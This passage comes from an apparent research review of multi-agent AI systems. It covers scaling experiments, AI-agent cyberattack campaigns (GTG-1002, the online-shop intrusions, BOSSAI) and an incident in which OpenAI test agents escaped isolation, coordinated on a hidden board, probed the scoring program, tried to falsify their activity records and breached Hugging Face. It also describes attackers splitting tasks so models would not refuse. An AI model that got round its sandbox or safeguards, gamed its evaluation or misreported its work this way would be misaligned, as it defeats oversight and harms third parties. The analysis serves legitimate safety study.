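Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let C be everything a single agent can read, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Because the team makes M from C alone, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

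I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as any team that worked from M. Real models make imperfect use of long or confusing texts, so a well-designed team can sometimes catch up. The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything. It doesn't apply when different agents hold different facts, because messages can then give an agent information it would otherwise lack.

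Tran and Kiela tested the theory by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29% and debating teams 37%. With 500 tokens, the averages were 39% and 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

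The experiments above used questions with short answers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead tested agents on tasks that required using tools over many steps, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each team had at most four agents, which shared the same limit on total reasoning rounds as a single agent. In one arrangement, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so a fall from 50% to 25% would appear as −50%.

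| Task | Success rate of one agent | Agents that never communicated | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The financial tasks divide naturally, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. Teams split this work among several agents, including one that checked an inventory they could all already see.

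Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that weak agents benefit more than strong ones from working in groups, as Li and colleagues had found with voting. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results. The software and command-line tests used just 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in their results mean little.

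The losses for agents that never communicated are poor evidence that separately deployed agents are harmless. Each agent had only a share of the team's reasoning rounds, whereas strangers who each deploy an agent give it its own computing budget. Equal total computation is the right condition for an engineer deciding how best to use a fixed budget, but not for studying separate operators. The program that joined the agents' outputs also had no way to pick out the best one, though the harm from separately deployed agents may depend on the most successful agent alone.

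### Up to 1,024 agents on one program

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested teams of up to 1,024 agents. The agents had to rebuild a program from its finished version without seeing the source code, as in one of Anthropic's group tests of Opus 5. All used the same strong OpenAI model and had no internet access. No agent was in charge. Each read a shared board of findings, announced which part it would work on, wrote the code and merged it into the common program.

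On five especially hard programs, one agent passed an average of 19.3% of the tests after six hours. Eight agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. The experiment also included a run with 1,024 agents on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent passed 33.9% of the pandoc tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so even the largest group was far from producing a complete copy.

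Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same clock time, so larger teams had far more computation. The agents started one after another, and the last of the 1,024 joined after about an hour and three quarters. The full team still had about 800 times as much working time as the single agent, and it passed 1.6 times as many tests. Crawley and Tanaka describe the gains as logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the team adds about the same amount. On pandoc, the doublings up to 128 agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points each, and the three from 128 to 1,024 added 1.4 each.

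The gain in speed was more impressive. The team of 128 had passed 30% of the pandoc tests by the half-hour mark, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The single agent needed more than two hours to reach the same score. The team used more agent time to get there, about 15 hours compared with somewhere between two and six for the single agent, but an attacker in a hurry might accept that.

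This leaderless team differed from a population of separate agents because an operator had designed its cooperation in advance, even though nobody managed it during the run. The agents had a common goal and identical instructions, which told each of them to announce its plans and share its findings.

In computer security, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent systems. The ratio alone does not show how much of the gain came from extra computation. The test also included only 14 software flaws, so a few more successes by the earlier systems would have lowered the ratio considerably.

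### Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws

Finding flaws in software is easier to divide among agents than writing a program, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* compared two ways of using many agents to find flaws. In the first, 45 agents, each with its own computer, shared a forum and received identical instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the second, agents worked alone, each on an assigned section of code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

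The group with a forum, which Anthropic calls a swarm, found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. The swarm used about four times as many tokens, but it found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it is reasonable to compare the two groups by flaws per million tokens.

| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
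| Flaws in the projects' core code | about 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it could search anywhere in each project, while they had instructions to search only the core code. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code, where the independent agents never looked. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable.

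The figure of 4.9 probably understates the swarm's rate a little, because it includes tokens that the swarm used outside the core code. If the swarm used half of its tokens there, its rate within the core code was 9.9. The swarm's true advantage per token therefore lies between one and a half and three times. Some of this advantage may come from the forum, since the agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and some may come from the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. A third group, free to look anywhere but unable to communicate, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

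The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the independent agents added only nine. Anthropic takes the low overlap between the two lists as a sign that the methods complement each other, but the overlap is low mostly because the swarm found so many more flaws.

The model's ability also mattered a great deal. A swarm running on Opus 4.8, a weaker model, found 41 flaws, although the two swarms may not have used the same number of tokens. The experiment is good evidence that many strong agents can search a large body of code in parallel, with or without a forum. It offers little evidence about agents that could not find such flaws alone.

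### Larger groups that did worse

Coordination becomes harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for two older models. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were ever settled. Agents running most newer models avoided conflicts largely by each working in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high share of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and giving the agents assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference.

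Other experiments found similar limits. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents exchanged messages across a network to solve problems such as choosing a leader or reaching a consensus. Their success rate fell steadily as the network grew and was close to zero at 100 agents. These agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and Zhan and colleagues' much larger teams kept improving, so 100 agents is not a general limit. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested identical agents that worked in sequence. Adding agents brought diminishing gains and eventually reduced performance. Li and Gu attribute the decline to coordination overhead and found that long texts alone could not explain it.

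### Facts that only one member knows

Scattered public information can become dangerous when it is combined, so it matters whether a group of agents can combine it without help. Researchers test this ability with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that every agent knows favour a wrong choice. Other facts favour the right choice, but each agent knows only some of them. The group succeeds if its members share what they alone know and the others give it enough weight. Human groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

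Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote for one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 rounds with each model, so luck does not explain differences this large.

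Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test on a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Five copies had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw four shared facts that favoured a decoy and two of the six facts that favoured the best candidate. After a debate, the group chose the best candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A single copy given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

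The debate records help explain the failure. Every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone held in only 6% of cases. Agents also reinforced one another's mistakes. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the decoy, the agent changed its mind about 4% of the time. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the peers' messages with messages about unrelated cases, it changed its mind 63% of the time. Groups that received the irrelevant messages were right 24.8% of the time, more often than groups that had a real discussion.

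Agents that never communicated did worse still. A vote among five agents with partial facts was right 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 30 was right 1.0% of the time. Each agent was more likely to choose the decoy than the best candidate, so adding voters made the wrong result more likely. Under the coverage formula, more attempts always help, but they didn't here because the group had to settle on one choice.

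These results seem to conflict with those from Park and colleagues' puzzle games, in which teams of fairly weak agents gained a great deal from a shared log. One difference may be that an agent in a game can test a discovery, whereas an agent in a hidden-profile task has to take another agent's word for a fact and judge how much it matters. Weak agents may therefore be much better at pooling findings they can check than findings they have to weigh.

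A group of agents may fail to combine its information in discussion, but a person could collect every member's facts and give them to one model. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, even a small model given all the facts was nearly always right. Real information gathering is messier, and Lermen and colleagues needed a strong model to identify people from scattered posts. Still, stopping agents from talking to each other would not remove the danger if somebody could read all of their results.

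### Identical models and identical choices

How many different things a group of agents tries depends on how much its members differ. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, so the group chose at most 13 different names. In another experiment, agents could write fiction on any subject, and several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

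The agents' failures are correlated, and so are their earlier choices of what to attempt. If agents that were free to choose targets behaved the same way, a large population might examine a few obvious targets repeatedly and leave the rest alone. It would examine fewer targets than the same number of agents choosing at random, but would give the popular ones much more attention.

Many agents using the same system can do damage even when none of them intends to. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many of them independently wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An outside observer could easily have mistaken this for a deliberate flood attack.

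Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. Experiments that give every agent the same model and instructions probably exaggerate the effect for a population with thousands of operators, but nobody has measured by how much.

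### What remains without communication

None of these experiments used agents with separate operators. The closest evidence comes from setups in which agents could not exchange messages, where the gains depended on whether a single agent's result was useful by itself. Anthropic's independent agents found real flaws without help from one another. Kim and colleagues' separate agents did well at financial analysis, where a program could put their findings side by side, but very badly at planning, where one agent's work was of little use without the others'.

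Scanning and collecting public information are both the first kind of task. In scanning, a reply from one address is informative whatever happens at the others. Deciding what a large collection of facts means is closer to a hidden-profile task, and agents that each hold a few of the facts are likely to get it wrong. A population of weak agents that never communicate could therefore gather a lot of information without understanding it. Many of them might also search the same places unless they were assigned sections, as Anthropic's independent agents were.

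Agents can also adjust to one another without sending messages. In a pricing game, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Because they had separate goals and no common instruction to cooperate, they resembled separately deployed agents more closely than members of a swarm do. Some of the matching may have occurred because the agents ran on similar models, but the public list alone was enough for each to respond to the others' offers.

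## Intrusions in which one operator ran many AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Attackers have run groups of AI agents against real organisations since 2025. Nobody gave a single agent the same task for comparison, so the only way to judge what the extra agents contributed is to look at how each attack proceeded. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, and victims and governments have confirmed only parts of it.

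### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude agents to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. The group divided the work so that each request looked harmless on its own.

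Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, and approved which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second. But it could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work the members did elsewhere, such as building the system that ran the agents, would be hard to count.

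Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account, because the company names no victims and gives none of the technical traces that security researchers usually publish so that others can look for the same attacker. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attacks, is more cautious about who was responsible and writes only of a "likely China nexus". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it presents the case as a reason to use its models for defence, but it also makes the unflattering admission that its product helped spies get into government agencies.

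### More than 100 companies in three weeks

A year later, a criminal ran a much broader campaign. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, explains that he could read what attackers' AI agents were doing because the attackers had left the control panels of their AI systems open to anyone on the web. He judged more than 20 panels to be probably malicious. Fourteen of these, which held over 1,100 attack projects in total, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking hacker or group. The agents on each project posted their discoveries to a record they could all read.

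Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article, describes a campaign that began on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful attack typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland put the total cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per success.

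The hacker did very little of this work. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and Fagerland thinks the hacker had also largely automated the supply of targets. A person could add hints while the agents worked, but the agents could carry out an attack from start to finish without them.

Reuters examined the hacker's records itself and identified victims that Fagerland had not named. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a site that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The other victims did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The figure of more than 100 therefore depends mostly on the agents'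 own records, and agents in other campaigns have recorded successes that never happened.

Success rates also vary widely with the choice of targets. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a smaller campaign on the same platform that gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations, compared with about one site in 12 in the larger campaign.

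### Twelve agents against Taiwan's emergency services

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a system of 12 agents with different but sometimes overlapping jobs. Some built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. Acronis attributes the system and the attacks to one person in Taiwan, who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and military systems.

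The agents reached systems or collected data at about ten of these organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The stolen dispatch records covered seven districts of Taipei and gave the time, type and street of each emergency. The agents also found a fire department platform that let anyone view patients' heart readings and ambulance video. Acronis lists medical data among the stolen material in its summary, but in its detailed account of this platform it says only that the records were open to view, as The Hacker News points out.

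The attacking agents were probably weaker than those in the other campaigns. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to attack anything, so the operator used less capable models that ran on his own equipment and had no safety training. Anderson had warned in August that models with freely downloadable weights remain highly vulnerable to misuse, because refusals are their main safeguard. The operator's models made many errors. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that some agents listed weaknesses that did not exist and classified failed attacks as successes. The operator had also told the agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their task.

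The 12 agents did not communicate with one another, although Acronis calls the system a mesh. The operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another by hand. Any pooling of results therefore depended on his ability to recognise which ones were worth passing on, while the agents produced more material than he could easily read.

Taiwanese authorities have since confirmed that somebody used AI agents to take emergency data. According to *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, prosecutors allege that a funeral operator worked with three hackers from April 2026. The hackers' agents allegedly broke into systems of the national fire agency and the fire department in Taoyuan, a city near Taipei. Funeral businesses bought the information so they could approach families immediately after a death. A court ordered the funeral operator and two of the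 hackers into custody. Radar Digital adds that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau named BOSSAI as the system the hackers used.

The official account only partly matches Acronis's. Acronis is confident that it saw one operator, while the prosecutors describe several hackers. That operator may have had partners who left no trace on his server, or other people may have used the same system. Acronis also found no confirmed access to the national fire agency's login portal, although the hackers could have reached the agency's data another way. The arrests support the claim that the agents did real damage in Taiwan, but they don't confirm the rest of the operation in 11 countries.

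Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had already confirmed a separate July attack in which overseas hackers used AI agents against government agencies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry said the agencies had "handled" the incident, CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports. The security company Dream reconstructed an attack from the first four days of July. Dream counted up to eight agents in twelve waves, according to Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a summary of several companies' research.

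### Forty-four agents aimed at Japan

The system with the most agents had the fewest reported results. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three attackers' servers that the security company TrendAI analysed. On one of them, an attacker had divided the stages of an attack among 44 agents. During a short period in October 2026, the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. TrendAI took the uniform reports as a sign that the system ran the process itself, without an operator taking notes. The Hacker News describes no successful break-in by these agents.

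The other two servers belonged to attackers who did more of the work themselves. One led an attack with AI help in August and September, and stole land records, login details and email from an organisation's mapping server. The other was an experienced hacker who used AI only to develop tools and had run at least six campaigns since January. TrendAI does not know which models any of the attackers used, so the lack of reported break-ins by the 44 agents could reflect a weak model, well-defended targets or a short campaign.

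The number 44 is also a poor measure of size. Each agent handled one part of a job that a single system managed, so Crawley and Tanaka would count all 44 as one unit.

### Whether one agent could have done the same

An attack in May 2026 used only one agent. According to Softprom, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the operator gave a single command and the agent tried about 460 targets by itself. Most of its attempts failed, but Unit 42 confirmed that the operation took data from 3 systems and ran commands on 11 others.

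| Campaign | Agents | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Several groups | About 30 organisations | Break-ins at "a handful" |
| Online shops (Claims Journal) | Unclear | Over 1,200 websites | Break-ins at over 100 companies |
| Taiwan and elsewhere (The Hacker News) | 12 | Hundreds of organisations | Access or data at about 10 |
| Japan (The Hacker News) | 44 | At least 19 organisations | No break-in described |
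| One agent, May 2026 (Softprom) | 1 | About 460 | 14 systems affected |

The targets differed too much for the table to show which arrangement worked best. It does show that one agent can try hundreds of targets, so an operator doesn't need a group of agents just to try many targets. The autumn 2026 cases may be unusual, because researchers learned about them from servers that the attackers had failed to secure. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels, and assumes that state-sponsored attackers know how to protect their panels.

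The clearest gain from running many agents was speed. At 23 hours each, 100 successful break-ins would take one agent about 96 days. If failed attempts took as long, all 1,200 attempts would take more than three years. At that pace, one agent would have tried about 22 sites in the three weeks the campaign had been running, and broken into perhaps two. The difference may be smaller, since the agents might have given up on some sites early. Given enough time, one agent could presumably have made the same attempts in sequence.

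There is less evidence that groups of agents could do anything new. TrendAI (2026) reports that during the first half of the year, one agent did reconnaissance and moved through a target's network by itself. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found that agents used standard tools in the campaigns they tracked. TrendAI said of the attacks on Japan that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though attackers can now try thousands at once.

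Some of the break-ins still took considerable skill. In one case, agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, then looked for related systems and got into one after hours of trial and error. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years. The agents' shared record may have helped them, as a shared record helped the teams in Park and colleagues' puzzle games. But a single agent could have kept a record of its own failures, and nobody has tested whether it would have found the same way in.

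Giving one agent more time might not have been enough for GTG-1002, because an agent that saw the whole job might have refused it. The group removed that obstacle by dividing the job so that no agent saw the whole plan. It did not need many agents for this, since it could have given the parts to one agent at a time in separate sessions. Running the agents at the same time only made the campaign faster.

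The operation in Taiwan benefited from combining different models, much as Jones and colleagues' tests of safe models would predict. The commercial models were better at building the system but refused to carry out attacks, so the operator needed the modified models for those, even though they made more mistakes. Adding more copies of either kind would not have made up for what that kind lacked. However, a skilled programmer could have built the system without the commercial models, so they may only have saved the operator time and study.

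Speed can also determine what an attack achieves. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them over the ten days after it detected the campaign. If the group had attacked its 30 targets one by one, it might have lost its accounts before it reached most of them. But slower activity might have gone unnoticed for longer, so using more agents would not always help an attacker.

### What the common operator supplied

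In all of the multi-agent campaigns, the agents' results were useful together because they served one operator's goal. The operator chose the kind of target and kept whatever the agents found. In Taiwan, the operator also passed information between agents, and GTG-1002's members had to discard results Claude had invented. Separately deployed agents would have no shared operator to do this work, though the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to share their methods themselves.

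Some of the harm did not depend on a common operator. If 1,200 people had each sent the same kind of agent to attack one of the online shops, about 100 of the attacks would still have succeeded. But 1,200 people would have had to decide to commit a crime. In the actual campaign, only one person had to decide and write a few lines of instructions, which is evidence of how much harm one person can now do with agents.

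Fagerland's records include a few apparently unconnected operators. Besides the most active hacker, one attacker stole a large collection of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. They used the same software without any apparent common plan, so in that respect they are closer to separate deployment than the agents within any one campaign. But each operator already intended serious harm and had agents that could attempt it, and the records contain no sign that their results combined into something none of them could have achieved alone.

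## Separately deployed agents that came into contact, 2026

Fagerland's records show no sign that the unconnected attackers shared what their agents found. But agents can make contact without their operators arranging it, as happened in 2026 on a social network, inside OpenAI's testing systems and on ordinary public websites.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which read and write posts largely by themselves once a person has set them up. In early 2026 it brought together agents that private owners ran for their own purposes, so it resembles separate deployment more closely than any of the attacks do.

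According to BriefGlance's *AI's Shadow Network*, the company 10a Labs analysed more than 228,000 posts from nearly 40,000 AI accounts over 17 days, or about one post per account every three days. Malicious posts appeared in the site's core communities, so agents came across them during ordinary reading.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of operators, because one person can set up many agents. If a few enthusiasts ran most of the accounts, Moltbook was closer to a handful of operators with many agents each than to 40,000 unrelated operators.

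The findings are also about what agents posted and read. They do not include a harmful task that agents with different owners completed together. A malicious post could lead to one if many agents followed its instructions, but whoever wrote the post would have supplied the plan.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

The best-documented contact between agents took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI gave each agent its own virtual computer and intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

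Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what went wrong. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

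Many of the agents were given exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises were of this kind, and that they made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck kept looking for other routes. They all installed software through the same internal service, where they noticed traces of one another and began leaving notes.

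In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether other agents had it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which erased the notes, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. One of them posted a request for help on what became the main board, and within three hours 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Only a small minority ever used the board, but one was enough to start it. If one agent in 10,000 would leave the first message, a test of 100 agents would have a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Small tests could therefore easily miss behaviour that is almost certain to appear in a large population.

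These agents met only half the definition of independent deployment. They had no common instruction or planned communication, but they had a single operator. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They weren't weak either, since they found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have.

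### How the agents divided the work

Agents often posted questions and requests on the first evening, but they soon used the board mostly to share information and ideas. Some agents with identical exercises formed teams. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same exercise as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer took over the research.

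That newcomer became the main organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The organiser's written reasoning listed "too many duplicate efforts" as a problem, which is the usual result of searching without a plan.

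Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. One agent could own a resource and place a hold on it, and others could veto a proposed change. In one case, when a file had disappeared and its owner was not responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. These rules did not always work. Another agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI also quotes a complaint that one agent had ignored requests to pause and was blocking a queue the writer's group was using.

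On 13 July, after an agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

This was probably easier because the agents shared a model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. They suggest that copies of one model with similar tasks already had much of the context. Agents from different developers might find it harder to understand one another, although they could write in plain English.

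### Why some agents risked their own tests

Many agents had the correct code for their exercise within hours because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its codes. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. If so, an agent that had already seen its code by other means had failed. The agents called such an agent "poisoned".

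Agents that had been poisoned or had almost run out of budget had little to lose from an experiment that might end their run. The organiser assigned some long-running agents to recruit them as volunteers. One volunteer promised to report what happened when it tried to make its own computer reset, which might crash it permanently. The attempt ended its run and it never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents posted increasingly firm warnings not to repeat the experiment.

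Some volunteers had more to lose, including one that still had a very large budget. It hesitated but agreed after others urged it to go ahead, writing in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents put their own tests first. The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it decided the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the others.

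Training may explain part of this willingness. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and believes the unauthorised contact began as an extension of that training. An agent trained to accept assignments from other agents may also accept them from agents it was never supposed to have contact with.

Agents with separate owners would probably make such sacrifices less often. OpenAI's volunteers mostly gave up test runs that were nearly worthless to them, but a private owner paying for a job would notice if the agent abandoned it to help strangers.

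### What one agent probably could not have done

Wijk and colleagues identify several results that they think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time. The table lists four of these results and the main obstacle a single agent would have faced in each.

| Project | How far the agents got | Obstacle for a lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing unsolvable exercises with solvable ones | They built many solvable versions but never managed to substitute one | Trying the substitution could destroy the agent's own exercise |
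| Learning how scoring worked | They recovered the beginning of the command that started it | Scoring began only after the agent had stopped |
| Altering their own activity records | Small tests worked, but they found no way to change earlier entries | A failed test could end the agent's run |
| Understanding why their computers reset | They recorded when resets happened and learned a minor detail of how they worked | A reset erased the agent's recent memory |

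In each project, the agent that ran an experiment might not be able to use the result. This was clearest in the scoring project, where an agent stopped as soon as it submitted its answer. It could leave behind a program to report what happened next, but another agent had to receive the report. A larger budget would not have solved this, so testing one agent with the whole group's budget would have missed it. The essential advantage was a record that outlasted each agent, so a series of agents that each read their predecessors' notes could have done the same work more slowly, without 1,200 agents running at once.

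It is much less clear whether coordination helped the agents overall. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents never found a general way around the scoring program during the period studied. The researchers could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. They also had no comparison group of isolated agents with the same budget, as Anthropic did in its 45-agent search for software flaws.

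The board may even have lowered the agents' scores. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent got its code, so any agent with the right code could have passed by submitting it. But posts on the board warned newcomers that this would fail. A lone agent might have made the same mistake after reading the same paper, but the board spread it to agents that had not read the paper, much as sharing information helped spread errors in the hidden-profile experiments.

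### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the attempt to understand the scoring program. Agents hoped that Hugging Face's private datasets would contain records of earlier tests. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon took part.

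That afternoon, a different agent became able to run programs on the servers. By the following morning, the group had reached private database records and code. Many of the agents then stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier tests. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

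A few individual agents made the crucial discoveries, which suggests that the breadth of the search mattered a great deal. With hundreds of agents searching, only one had to find working credentials, and the others could start from that discovery because the agents pooled what they found. One strong agent might have managed the whole sequence, since the same agent took the first two steps, but it would probably have been slower. The group went from reading its first data to controlling much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in about a day.

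### How reliable the investigation is

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues. The dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and most of a later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any important removal is indicated in the text.

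The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One assistant missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. These assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators fear this made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that their assistants had misled them deliberately.

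The figures for the size of the incident are more reliable than the account of how well the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, but every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test.

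### Contact through public websites

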